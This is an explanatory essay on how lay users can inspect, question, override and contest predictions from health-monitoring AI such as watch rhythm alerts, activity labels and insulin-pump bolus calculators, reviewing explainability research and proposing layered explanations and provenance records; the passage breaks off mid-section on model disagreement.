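# How lay users can inspect, question and override the predictions of health-monitoring AI

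## What health-monitoring AI predicts and what its user can do about it

Health-monitoring systems estimate a person's state of health from measurements of their body or home. The sensors may be in a watch, a chest strap, a glucose monitor or a box on the living-room wall. Their raw readings, such as the light measurements from a wrist sensor, mean little to most people. A model is a program that turns these readings into an estimate of something the user wants to know, such as her heart rate. Some models use rules written by an expert, while others use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from many recorded examples.

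A prediction here means anything a model infers from data, even about the present. A label such as "asleep" or "walking" is a prediction, and so is an alert about an abnormal reading. Other predictions are about the future. *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics* (Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that warn of low or high blood sugar up to 60 minutes in advance. *Semantic Web technologies in sensor-based personal health monitoring systems* (Nzomo and Moodley, 2024) surveys systems including one that estimates the risk of a stroke within seven days and another that grades the risk of heart failure over four years.

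Many recipients of these predictions are lay users, who use the system for their own health or a relative's and have no training in medicine or machine learning. Their ability to judge a prediction varies a great deal. For example, a woman's watch might log her bicycle ride to work as a walk, which she knows is wrong because she was on the bicycle. The same watch could show her a message when she wakes, reporting signs of an irregular heart rhythm at three in the morning. She slept through it and feels well, but she has no evidence of her own about her heart rhythm at that time.

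### From the sensor to the screen

For the rhythm alert, an LED on the back of the watch shines into the skin and a detector measures how much light returns. That amount changes with the volume of blood in the vessels, so each heartbeat produces a small wave in the signal. This technique is called photoplethysmography (PPG). *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring* (Osonuga, Dave and colleagues, 2026) lists poor signal quality during movement and lower accuracy on darker skin among its known weaknesses. Such errors enter the data before any model runs, and later steps can only partly correct them.

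Next the software cleans the signal. It can compare the light readings with those of the accelerometer, the sensor that registers movement, and remove disturbances caused by the arm. Nzomo and Moodley found that some systems fill a missing reading with an average or the previous reading, while others delete values outside the expected range. Filling a gap gives the model a number that no sensor measured. Deletion can remove important events. One stroke-monitoring system in their survey discards heartbeats that lack the usual electrical spike, and these may include premature beats and beats that start in the wrong part of the heart. A rhythm alert that used data cleaned this way would be missing some evidence.

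The software computes features from the cleaned signal, which are the summary quantities that the model uses. For heart rhythm, these include the time between successive beats and how much that time varies. If the software misses a wave or counts one twice, a steady heartbeat can look irregular.

The model takes the features and gives each possible answer a number, say 0.8 for "irregular" and 0.2 for "regular". How good these numbers are depends partly on the recordings that developers used to build the model, which may do worse on people unlike those recorded. The numbers can be read as probabilities only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about eight in ten of the cases given 0.8 for "irregular" are in fact irregular, and this needs a separate check.

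A threshold then turns the number into a decision. If the designers set it at 0.7, a score of 0.8 triggers the alert and a score of 0.69 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more real episodes but also raises more false alarms. The designers therefore decide on the user's behalf which mistake is worse, though the user suffers the consequences of both. Any fixed threshold also separates readings that hardly differ. For example, by the general convention that Nzomo and Moodley give, a heart rate of 100 beats per minute is normal and 101 is fast.

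An on-screen alert such as "Signs of an irregular rhythm" gives no probability or signal quality, and a worried reader may mistake it for a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly, often in episodes that come and go. The Apple Heart Study tested such notifications in more than 400,000 people. Osonuga and colleagues report in their review that 0.52% of them, or just over 2,000 people, received one. Some of these people later wore a patch that records the heart's electrical activity, and it confirmed atrial fibrillation in about 34% of those who returned usable data. But when the researchers compared notifications with patch recordings from the same moment, about 84% of the notifications were correct. The reviewers attribute the difference largely to the delay before the patch was worn and to the episodic nature of the disorder.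 A user therefore can't conclude that an alert was false just because a later test is clean or because they feel well.

The bicycle ride passes through the same stages with different inputs. The accelerometer records wrist movement, and the features describe how strong and regular it is. Suppose that road vibration through the handlebar resembles footsteps, and the model gives 0.5 to walking, 0.4 to cycling and 0.1 to everything else. In the last step, the software keeps only the highest-scoring activity, so the watch logs a walk and the log doesn't show that cycling came close.

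### Inspecting, asking, overriding, contesting

A user who doubts a prediction can do four different things about it, and each makes its own demands on the system.

Inspecting means looking at what the system stored about a prediction, which covers the data behind it, the model that made it, how probable it was and what else it might have been. Inspection changes nothing, but it is possible only if the software stored this information when it made the prediction. Asking means typing a question or pressing a button to get an answer that the first screen did not contain. The cyclist might ask why the watch logged a walk, and the woman with the alert might ask whether a loose strap could have caused it.

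Overriding a prediction means replacing or rejecting it and having the system act on that change. When a cyclist changes "walk" to "ride", for example, the distance and calorie totals should change too. If only the label on the screen changes, she has not overridden the prediction. Contesting a prediction means disputing it and having it reviewed, either by the system, which might analyse the signal again, or by a person with the competence and authority to decide.

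Overriding is enough for the ride, because she has better evidence than the model and a mistake would do little harm. But a button marked "not irregular" would let her dismiss the alert just because she felt nothing. It would be more useful to let her check whether the signal was clean and how long the episode lasted, and then contest the alert, for instance by taking the recording to a doctor.

A system can let its user inspect, question or override a prediction without allowing all three. A fitness app might let its user delete a workout without showing why it logged one, and a risk calculator might give a long explanation but accept no correction. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, a 2026 narrative review, draws on research into explanation, trust and over-reliance to argue that transparency supports safe reliance only if people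 can inspect the reasons, the data, the remaining uncertainty and the alternatives. It proposes a practical test of whether people understand a recommendation well enough to use, review, modify or reject it. No trial supports this test, but it is useful because a system can display a lot of information and still fail it.

### Interpretable models and explainable systems

Many writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but they are different properties. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its working directly. The rule "alert if the resting heart rate stays above 100 for ten minutes" is an interpretable model, since anyone with the readings can check it by hand. A large neural network is not interpretable, because it combines its inputs through too many numerical weights for a person to follow. Explainability is a property of the whole system. A system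 is explainable if it can give an understandable account of its output, whether or not anyone can follow the model.

Developers can explain a model that is too complex to follow by running a second method, called a post hoc method, on the finished model to produce an account of what it did. An app can also use a simple rule without ever showing it to the user. Some systems are clear in one part and opaque in another. Nzomo and Moodley describe a heart-disease monitor that predicts disease with a deep neural network and then chooses its recommendations by written rules. A user could see how the diagnosis led to the advice, but not how her data led to the diagnosis.

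The distinction matters for reading Nzomo and Moodley's survey, because they treat the two words as essentially equivalent. They searched six digital libraries in February 2024 and selected 43 health-monitoring systems that use semantic-web technology, which stores medical knowledge as formal descriptions of concepts and the relations between them. Only six of the systems are described, explicitly or by implication, as giving users any form of explanation, and one of those six puts it in the system logs, where few patients would look. They found no mention of a post hoc method in any of the 43, and none of the systems that recommend a treatment or a change of habits offers more than one option. They rated explainability as low in 35 systems, medium in eight and high in none.

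Even these ratings overstate how well the systems serve lay users. Two of the six criteria give credit for interpretable techniques, and nearly all the systems contain if-then rules, so a system could score points without showing its user anything. More than half of the systems (23) also did nothing to handle uncertainty, so they can give users little information about how certain a result is. The survey covers systems from academic papers and excludes those that deal only with fitness or activity recognition, so it cannot show how often watches on the market explain their predictions. Still, if-then rules are among the easiest parts of a computer system to show to a person, and the papers on most of these systems do not report showing them.

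### The lay user and the clinician

Abdelaal and colleagues reviewed 25 studies from 2018 to 2022 that applied explanation methods to data from wearable devices. Of these, 22 used post hoc methods. The reviewers note that many papers on explainability present models built for clinicians, for example to detect opioid use or to track how people with multiple sclerosis walk. Only five of the 25 studies tested their explanations on potential users, all of them lay people who were either healthy or had raised blood pressure. None of the studies tested explanations on clinicians, even when the explanations were meant for them. The tests on lay people ranged from a survey of a few minutes to a six-month trial, and some had very few participants, so the evidence on lay users is thin.

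Outside wearables, the 2026 study *Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked cardiovascular professionals to compare three kinds of explanation in a prototype warning system for chronic heart failure. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review from the same year, brings together studies of healthcare professionals' views. Participants in those studies wanted to exercise their professional judgement and override recommendations they thought inaccurate.

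To question a prediction, a user needs some basis for judging it. A cardiologist who doubts a rhythm alert can look at the trace, compare it with others she has read and show it to a colleague. A lay user who gets the same alert on her watch has no such experience to draw on. Because the heart is her own, she may be quicker to panic or to ignore the alert, and at night she may have nobody to ask. *Selective Trust* (Van Arum, Genç and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 184 people and interviewed 24 of them about an AI adviser on physical activity, observes that what researchers have learned about clinicians working with AI has not yet carried over to personal health decisions. It also cites earlier work in which people with little health knowledge struggled to understand health information and the implications of their decisions.

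Lay users can judge some predictions as well as clinicians can. A cyclist, for example, knows how she got to work. Clinicians also don't always want more technical detail. In two studies in the hospital review, participants cared about the output and had no interest in understanding the model. The main difference between the two groups is that clinicians are better equipped to check a medical claim. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review from a field outside monitoring, recommends telling patients in plain language what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options.

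In *Explaining complex machine learning platforms to members of the general public* (2021), Eardley, Soubutts and colleagues at the University of Bristol studied what lay people ask for in explanations of SPHERE, a platform of home sensors that uses machine learning to recognise daily activities. They first interviewed eight members of the team that built and ran it. They then drafted explanations of three parts: a sensor, the collection of labelled examples, and a form of machine learning that finds patterns without labels. They wrote each explanation at three levels of technical detail. Nine people compared the versions, six with type 2 diabetes and three who lived with someone who had it.

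On all three topics, the participants found the most technical version far too complex, scary or off-putting. They saw no point in reading about steps that a technician would carry out for them, but they asked for more about what each sensor did and where it would sit in the home. The researchers wrote and tested a guide along these lines. People broadly understood what data SPHERE collected and how it would identify their activities, but they still wanted to know why it would be useful to them as people with diabetes.

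This evidence comes from only nine participants and one platform. The guide also explained a system to people deciding whether to have it in their homes, who would naturally ask about its benefits. Someone whose watch has just issued an alert may first want to know whether the alert is serious. In both situations, though, people want to know what the system means for them before they want to know how it works.

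In *Explanation before adoption*, a follow-up work on SPHERE, Tonkin and Eardley looked at how technicians introduced the platform to participants in person. They report that, besides written text and spoken explanation, the technicians used analogies, illustrated ideas with gestures, looked for common ground and checked how much the listener had understood.

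## What to show first and what to show on request

The technicians who introduced SPHERE could check what a listener had understood before they said more, but the designers of a watch can't see the user. They also have only a few centimetres of screen, so they must decide in advance what the user reads first. One solution is a layered explanation, which splits the account of a prediction into levels. The shortest level appears with the prediction, and the user can open the others.

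Progressive disclosure is the design practice of revealing information in steps. It dates back to the Xerox Star, an office computer from 1981, and to early word processors, whose designers hid advanced controls so that beginners made fewer errors. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed using it to explain AI, noting that people in conversation give explanations when the situation calls for them. For a model that predicts a patient's risk of disease, they suggest first showing the risk with a short explanation in plain language. If the user asks for more, the system shows which factors contributed most to the score. Further requests bring up similar patients and their outcomes, then a tool for changing the patient's details to see how the risk changes. Springer and Whittaker did not test this design idea.

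### The rhythm alert in four levels

The night-time alert could work in a similar way. The wording and figures below are invented, and clinicians would have to settle the medical advice. When the woman wakes, her watch shows the first level:

> Possible irregular heart rhythm between 3:04 and 3:41 this morning.
>
> This is a prediction from your pulse signal. It is not a diagnosis.
>
> If you have chest pain, feel faint or have trouble breathing, get emergency help now. If you feel well, contact your doctor this week.
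>
> *Why did I get this?* / *Question this result*

Pressing "Why did I get this?" opens the second level:

> The time between your heartbeats kept changing, without a steady pattern. Atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, can look like this. So can extra heartbeats or a loose watch strap.
>
> The model put the chance of an irregular rhythm at 80%. It used only your pulse and movement. It had no information about your medical history or how you feel. Feeling well does not rule out an irregular rhythm.
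>
> *Show me the recording* / *Question this result*

The third level holds the evidence from that night:

> Your watch recorded 37 minutes. The signal was clear for 31 of them. The model ignored the other 6 because your arm was moving.
>
> In the clear part, the gap between one beat and the next ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 seconds. On the seven nights before, it mostly stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds.
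>
> *See the pulse trace* / *Save it for my doctor* / *About the model* / *Question this result*

The fourth describes the model:

> Night Rhythm model, version 4.2, installed on 3 March. It sends an alert when its score is 0.70 or higher. Last night's score was 0.80.
>
> The developers built it from recordings of 12,000 adults. It is less accurate when you move and on darker skin. It does not check for other heart problems.
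>
> *Download the full record* / *Question this result*

The levels explain what the alert means before how the model works, as people in the SPHERE study preferred. The first level leaves out nearly all the detail, but nothing in the later levels contradicts it, so a reader who stops there has not learned anything false. The third level gives her something to check without medical training. Even if she can't read a pulse trace, she can see that six minutes of data were unusable and that the night differed from the week before. Her doctor might go straight to this level.

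### What has to stay in view

The first screen should always show that the result is a prediction, how urgent it is, and that the user can dispute it, even if other details appear only on request.

*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes problems that arose when a commercial fitness app did not show users how it arrived at their training plans. The study was done with the makers of the app, Freeletics Bodyweight Coach, which calculates a weekly plan from details such as the user's weight, goals and fitness. Some users thought human coaches had written the plan and rang customer service to have the workouts adapted. Others misread the plan when the algorithm chose shorter workouts to let them recover, and did two or three days' training in one session, which can lead to injury.

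One line on the screen would have corrected the belief in human coaches. The users who crammed their workouts together also needed a reason, such as "This session is short so that your body can recover." Designers can therefore leave the reason for a later level only if users are unlikely to misuse the advice without it.

Health-monitoring systems have to show urgent warnings automatically, because nobody should have to press a button to learn that they need help now. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, collected recurring design patterns from 43 papers on systems for health professionals and discussed them with 12 professionals. In one pattern, the system withholds its prediction until clinicians have entered their own judgement, so that it does not sway them. But three of the professionals wanted to see high-risk predictions immediately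 in emergencies such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study leaves out systems for patients, but the argument for showing urgent predictions immediately is at least as strong for someone who is alone at night and has no medical training.

The details a user needs to dispute a prediction can come after the first screen. Projects by IF, a design studio, describes a pattern called *progressive disclosure*, which reveals step by step which automated service completed a task and what a person would need to seek redress. But a user who doesn't know she can object has no reason to look for those details, so the option to object should be on the first screen, where it also gives her something to do next. Anik and Bunt (2026) argue in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* that an explanation without a possible action can raise people's confidence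 and leave them passive. They suggest checking whether each explanation shows at least one appropriate next step.

### How much detail people want

Springer and Whittaker's evidence comes from the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. Its model has a list of 600 words with positive or negative weights, and it adds up the weights of the ones the writer uses. On average, its predictions differ from people's own mood ratings by about 16 points out of 100. The researchers built two versions with the same model. One showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its weight.

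For the first study, the researchers recruited 100 people online and kept 74 after checking their answers to open questions. Participants first watched an animation of each version and guessed how accurate it would be for them. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average against 4.24 for the gauge alone. They then wrote about an emotional experience with each version, half starting with the gauge and half with the coloured words. When asked which version they would rather use again, 37 chose each. Their trust in the two versions did not differ reliably either.

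Thirteen participants found the colours distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others noticed mistakes. One participant used the word "isolated" for the most negative thought in the text, and the program marked it as unimportant. About a quarter of those who preferred the gauge thought it took their writing as a whole into account, but it added up single words, just as the coloured version did.

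In the second study, 12 students thought aloud as they used the program, and the researchers analysed the ten sessions with usable audio. Half of the students saw the colours as they typed, and the rest saw them only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Some students wanted to see only the few most emotional words. One of them pressed the button, saw every word coloured and then tried to press it again for more. Springer and Whittaker based their proposal for successive levels on that one observation, so the idea is reasonable but has had very little testing. Their 2020 journal paper, which covers four studies of the same system, again reports that users expected the transparent version to do better but no longer thought so after using it.

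People may therefore be wrong about how explanations will affect them. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi and Solaiman, 2026), about 82% of 60 survey respondents thought explanations would increase their trust in a proposed tool for analysing patient reviews, but none of them had used it.

Detail did better in a more recent experiment with 32 people, again outside health. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested explanations of the data used to train an AI system that recommends properties. The explanation was either a summary or a detailed account, shown either all at once or in parts that the reader opened. Participants trusted the system more after the detailed account, thought it fairer and felt that they understood it better. They preferred the detail even though they reported more mental effort. Opening it in parts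 improved their sense of having learned something, but did not effectively reduce the effort.

A project web page about the experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives the opposite results for effort and preference. The paper's abstract and the related workshop paper agree, so they are the better guide.

Anik and Bunt qualify their result. Effort was moderate even with the detailed account, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but participants read some parts and overlooked others. Feeling that one understands a system is also different from understanding it. The researchers tried to measure actual understanding by asking people to list the system's advantages and disadvantages, but the answers were hard to score because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same text.

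The two sets of results may differ because the situations did. The E-meter's colours appeared while people were trying to write, whereas Anik and Bunt's participants had an explanation to read and a system to assess. The stakes may matter too. Eiband and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were content with a short explanation for a recommended book or film, but wanted more for a car or a house. The stakes of a heart warning are surely closer to those of choosing a house. But someone who has just woken up to that warning isn't sitting down to evaluate a system, as Anik and Bunt's participants were.

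Showing an explanation in steps saves effort mainly for people who stop early. Participants whose task was to assess the system had good reason to open everything, and those who did had as much to read as if it had all been shown at once. Watch designers should not rely on layers to make a long explanation easy to read. Layers can let users skip the parts they don't need, but each part still has to be readable.

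### Short explanations that are still true

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish an explanation's soundness, the extent to which what it states is true of the system, from its completeness, the extent to which it covers the whole system. Suppose the rhythm model combines a dozen features. The explanation "The time between your heartbeats kept changing" mentions only one of them, so it is sound but incomplete. "You get an alert whenever the gap changes by more than half a second" is easier to understand, but it is unsound if the model contains no such rule.

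The researchers tested both qualities with a music recommender and 17 people who had no background in computer science. Each participant heard up to eight recommended songs, received explanations on paper and told a researcher why they thought the system had chosen each song. The recommender used 100 decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no tests, to choose songs. Some participants saw a sample of the real trees, while others saw a much simpler substitute that used a single feature of the song, such as its loudness. The explanations also varied in how much they covered, and only some gave an overview of the whole process.

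Participants who received the soundest and most complete explanations achieved three of the four best scores for understanding, although the researchers had expected these explanations to overwhelm them. Those who saw the real trees without the overview scored among the worst. Participants who received the oversimplified but broad explanations thought them well worth the effort, but this group also gave the three lowest ratings of trust in them. One could not see why the system kept returning to loudness. Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best.

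For a layered explanation, they suggest that the first level should be sound but not complete, so it describes the model accurately but leaves some things out. An overview should also come before the technical detail, because detail alone served people poorly. When users don't think an explanation is worth their attention, Kulesza and colleagues instead advise making it less sound and keeping it complete. That may be acceptable for song recommendations, where a false reason does the listener little harm. But a woman who reads that her health alert came from a fast heartbeat, when the model used irregular gaps between beats, may wait for her heart to slow down and then dismiss the alert.

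Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a list of its inputs. The second level of the alert therefore states that the model had no information about the woman's medical history or how she felt. Otherwise she might assume that it had taken her medication into account.

### Errors that a simple screen hides

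Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback at first, even though it hides possible errors. Their participants started with rough theories about the E-meter, for example that a text with more green words than red ones must get a positive rating. Four of the 12 students thought the colours and the gauge disagreed. After some thought, one of them worked out that a strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

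Some of the apparent errors were also defensible. The model gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which puzzled several students. Other research has linked frequent use of "I" to depression and negative mood, so showing the weight made the program look worse than it was.

But the mistake with "isolated" was real, and the gauge hid that too. Users can contest only the errors they can see. Springer and Whittaker measured which version people preferred, how far they trusted it and how accurate they thought it was, but not whether they could tell a good rating from a bad one. A screen that hides mistakes has an advantage on all three measures because users don't see its errors. The researchers also note that errors had little consequence for their participants, and that people know their own feelings but may be less able to judge a medical diagnosis.

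Designers can keep the first screen simple by separating details of how the model works from signs that this particular result may be wrong. The weight of each feature can be shown on request. Poor signal quality, a close second possibility or a known weakness that affects this user should appear on the first level, because it affects whether she should believe the result. In the invented alert, the six lost minutes out of 37 can stay on the third level. If the watch had lost 30 of the 37, the first line should read "Possible irregular heart rhythm, but the signal was poor and this may be wrong." Sheng and colleagues describe a similar division for clinicians. Their pattern "Metadata on Demand" puts details such as the model's design behind a button, but three of the professionals they interviewed thought that critical facts, such as which hospital the training data came from, might stay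 in view.

Every warning on the first screen gives the user a reason to doubt a result that may be correct. Designers would need to decide how serious a weakness must be before it moves to the first screen, and they could set that threshold badly.

### What should open the next level

The four-level alert opens each further level only when the user clicks, so she can avoid explanations she doesn't want. One participant in the E-meter study would have minded the colours less with a switch to turn them on and off. But people have little reason to click if they haven't noticed anything odd, so they may never question a plausible wrong label, such as an hour of lying awake that the watch logged as sleep.

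People who choose what information to see also tend to look for what they already had in mind. In 2024, Anik and Bunt gave 39 people information about an automated hiring system's training data, either as a continuous story or as answers to questions that they could select. The format affected what people emphasised in their criticisms and how accurate the criticisms were. According to a project page about the study, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, people with the question format investigated only what they already suspected. The page is weaker evidence than the paper, but the same could happen with a watch. A woman who suspects that her strap is causing a wrong reading might ask only about the strap and never learn that the model is less accurate on her skin.

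The software can open a level of detail when the model's confidence is low, even if the user suspects nothing. For the bicycle ride, walking scored only slightly higher than cycling, so the watch could show both and ask the user which was right. This method is only as reliable as the confidence scores. It would miss errors made with high confidence, which users most need help to find. The rhythm alert, at 0.8, would probably count as confident. Poor signal quality is also a useful trigger because the software can measure it separately from the model's score.

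The third possible trigger is disagreement. In a pattern that Sheng and colleagues call "Hiding Explanations by Default", the system shows its result, and clinicians open the explanation when they need it, typically because they have reached a different conclusion. If they agree, the result alone may be enough to confirm their decision, which saves time. The pattern depends on users having their own opinion. The cyclist has one, but the woman who slept through her alert does not, so she might never see an explanation that is hidden until she disagrees.

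Springer and Whittaker reached a related proposal in a separate E-meter experiment with 41 people. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *What Are You Hiding?*, gave some participants the coloured words and others only the gauge. They then compared each person's rating of their own text with what they thought the program had rated it, both on a seven-point scale, and asked how accurate the program was. The results fit this equation:

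*rated accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74g − 1.41t + 1.06gt*

Here *g* is the gap between the two ratings, and *t* is 1 for people who saw the colours and 0 for the rest. If the program matched the writer's own view (*g* = 0), the equation gives a rated accuracy of 7.0 without the colours and 5.6 with them. If the program was two points off, it gives 3.5 without the colours and 4.2 with them. The explanation lowered rated accuracy when the gap was less than about 1.3 points and raised it when the gap was larger. The researchers concluded that a system should try to detect when it has violated a user's expectations and offer its explanation then.

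Whether that is good for the user depends on who is right. Only the writers knew how they had felt, so a large gap usually meant that the program was wrong, and the colours made this error seem smaller. If a watch shows an explanation only when its user objects, the explanation may persuade the user to accept a wrong prediction. The cyclist might read that road vibration looks like footsteps, find this reasonable and leave her ride logged as a walk. The correction button should therefore be next to the explanation, so that she can fix the label without first reading or accepting the reason.

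A system can detect some disagreements from what the user does, such as editing a label or pressing "Question this result". It can also check a prediction against its other data. If location data show the cyclist moving at a steady 20 kilometres an hour, the system can treat the label "walk" as doubtful before she sees it. For the rhythm alert, the watch could ask whether she has symptoms, but a "no" should not count as disagreement, because an irregular rhythm may cause no symptoms.

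None of these studies compares the three triggers with one another, so designers have to choose based on what each is likely to miss. Users who don't suspect an error have no reason to click, so a warning should appear automatically when confidence is low or signal quality is poor. Disagreement is most useful as a trigger for activities that the user can remember. For a rhythm alert at night, the second level could open automatically when the user first unlocks the watch, with the urgent advice still at the top.

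## Showing which model produced the prediction

The fourth level of the rhythm alert names one model, Night Rhythm version 4.2. But several models may contribute to a single alert, and a mistake in any one can make it wrong. In the invented watch, a signal-quality model sorts the pulse recording into usable and unusable minutes, and Night Rhythm scores the usable ones. Night Rhythm is a general model, meaning its developers built it from other people's recordings and it works the same way for every user. A personal model, which the watch fits to the woman's own earlier nights, works out what is normal for her. A language model (a program that generates text) may then turn the results into the sentences she reads.

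Another model may have logged the bicycle ride as a walk. The watch might normally recognise activities from wrist movement and location together, but switch to a fallback model that uses movement alone when it has no location signal.

A user who knows which model produced a prediction can better judge what could be wrong with it. The fallback model had less evidence than usual, so the cyclist has good reason to doubt its label. A general model may do worse for people unlike those whose recordings it was trained on. A personal model avoids that problem, but if the woman's rhythm was already irregular in the weeks it learned from, it will treat an irregular rhythm as normal. The language model never examined her heartbeat, so if it writes "You have atrial fibrillation", the wording is at fault and the score of 0.80 may still be sound. Likewise, a user of Nzomo and Moodley's heart-disease monitor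 could reject its rule-based advice and still take the neural network's diagnosis seriously.

### The record behind a prediction

The system can name the source later only if it saved a provenance record when it made the prediction. For the rhythm alert, the smallest useful record might look like this:

| What the watch saves | Entry for the alert | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Signal Check 2.0, Night Rhythm 4.2 | Whether these versions have a known fault |
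| Settings | Left wrist, standard sensitivity | Whether a wrong setting affected the result |
| Input window | Pulse and movement, 3:04 to 3:41 | Whether she was wearing the watch and lying still |
| Data quality | 31 of 37 minutes usable | Whether the model had enough to work with |
| Score and threshold | 0.80, alert from 0.70 | How close the alert came to not appearing |
| Time of prediction | 3:42 | Which software the watch was running |
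| Later corrections | None | Whether a person or an update has changed the result |

The system should show the alert threshold along with the model's version number. If an update lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70, a user could start receiving alerts even though neither her heart nor the model had changed.

Few lay users would want to read this table. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that research on explaining neural networks is more useful when it specifies who should act on an explanation and which decision it supports. The same applies to the record. A doctor or the maker's support staff may need every row, but the woman mainly has to decide how seriously to take the alert. Two sentences could be enough for her:

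> This alert came from Night Rhythm, a model trained on other people's recordings. It used 31 minutes of clear pulse signal from last night. Your watch has used this version of the model since 3 March, and nobody has changed the result.

A cyclist whose ride was labelled as walking could be told, "Your watch had no location signal, so it used wrist movement alone. Without location, it can mistake cycling for walking." This gives her a reason to correct the label, which she would not get from just the name of the model used when location is missing.

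### When an update changes old results

An update can also change results that a user has already seen. Hassan Dawood, a research fellow at Brigham and Women's Hospital, exported his daily heart rate variability (the variation in the time between beats) from his Apple Watch in September 2020 and again in April 2021, 9to5Mac reports. The exports covered the same period and should have been identical, but they differed. According to MacRumors' *Researchers Struggle to Use Apple Watch in Studies* (2021), the reported cause was a change in Apple's algorithms. A post on the Quantified Self forum, *Two Exports, Different Data*, calls this explanation a guess. It also quotes Dawood's collaborator, the Harvard biostatistician Jukka-Pekka Onnela, who warned that such changes "can invalidate even within-person comparisons".

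This was one man's watch, but anyone who follows a health measurement over months could have the same problem. If the number falls after an update, the user can't tell whether her body or the software changed. Other makers' products may have this problem too, since JMIR's *Decoding Heart Rate Variability Apps* describes an analysis of 206 apps that found gaps in how openly the apps explain their algorithms.

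When the maker updates the model, a safer choice is to keep each original result, store the recalculated one next to it with its version number, and mark the date of the update on the chart. If the maker doesn't recalculate old results, the chart mixes numbers from two models. Overwriting them with recalculated values makes the chart consistent but erases what the user saw and may have acted on.

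If the user wants to dispute the old number, a reviewer has to be able to reproduce it. That takes the original input, the settings, and the old versions of both the model and the software that cleaned the signal. Running Night Rhythm 4.2 on the same 31 minutes should give 0.80 again. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the record or the software. The reviewer could then run the latest version on the same data. If it gave 0.55, which is below the threshold, the woman would learn that the newer model would not have alerted her, but not which model was right about her heart. If the maker had deleted version 4.2, nobody could tell whether the lower score came from the new model or from a change in the data. For text from a language model, the system should save the exact words, because running the model again may produce different ones.

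Keeping these records takes storage, and pulse recordings are private, so a watch could reasonably keep full records for health alerts and much less for each logged walk.

### Three insulin pumps with the same settings

Insulin pumps show how much can depend on which program made a suggestion. Many people with type 1 diabetes use a pump with a bolus calculator, a program that suggests an insulin dose for a meal or a high glucose reading. Buchanan, Zabinsky and Ferrara-Cook (2021), in *Comparison of Insulin Pump Bolus Calculators Reveals Wide Variation in Dose Recommendations*, gave three makers' calculators identical settings. These were one unit of insulin for every 15 grams of carbohydrate, one unit for every 50 mg/dL of glucose above a target of 100, and three hours for a dose to wear off. When no earlier insulin was active, all three calculators used the same formula:

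*dose = carbohydrate / 15 + (glucose − 100) / 50*

The researchers began with three situations that each call for 4 units: a 60-gram meal at a glucose level of 100, a 30-gram meal at 200, and a reading of 300 with no food. They had each pump deliver the dose with nobody wearing it. One and two hours later, they entered new glucose readings and meals, which gave 108 further suggestions per pump.

The calculators now disagreed, most of all when glucose was below target. These are the suggested doses, in units, for 30 grams of carbohydrate at a glucose level of 75, two hours after the first dose:

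| Pump | First dose was for food | First dose was for both | First dose was for high glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulet Omnipod | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Medtronic MiniMed 670G | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tandem t:slim X2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the right-hand column, one pump suggests ten times as much insulin as another, mainly because the formulas differ in how they treat insulin still active from the first dose. All three start with 2 units for the food and subtract 0.5 because glucose is low, which leaves 1.5. The Medtronic formula subtracts nothing more. The Tandem formula also subtracts all the active insulin, which the pump estimates at 0.97 units. The Omnipod formula subtracts only the active insulin that the user took for high glucose, possibly because the meal is still using up the insulin taken for food. The pumps also estimate active insulin differently. After two hours, the Omnipod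 counted 1.35 of the original 4 units as active, and the other two counted about 1.

The Tandem formula's suggested dose also jumps between glucose levels of 99 and 100. At 100, the formula does not account for active insulin and suggests 2 units for this meal. At 99, it suggests about 1 unit if the user accepts the pump's offer to reduce the dose, as the researchers did each time.

The study did not measure how these doses would affect glucose, so it can't show which formula is best, and any of them may be defensible. But users tend to take the suggested dose. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* tested other calculators with 25 people, who took a median of about 90% of suggested doses without adjustment. The choice of formula will therefore often affect how much insulin a user takes.

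These calculators use interpretable formulas that were not learned from data, but the manuals often did not state them clearly, so Buchanan and colleagues had to deduce them from the doses. A provenance record that listed only settings and readings would be the same for all three pumps, and would not explain why a user's glucose changed when she switched brands and copied her settings across. The researchers recommend that makers publish their full calculations, with worked examples for standard situations. They do not want makers to adopt one formula, which they think could hold back better technology. A learned model would be harder to reconstruct, because 108 test cases would rarely be enough to work out how a large neural network computes its outputs.

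### Whether to show that models disagree

A watch with several models could also tell its user when they give different answers. Models can be equally accurate and still disagree about a particular night, because they make their mistakes on different cases. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, give the limit:

*share of cases where two models disagree ≤ error rate of one + error rate of the other*

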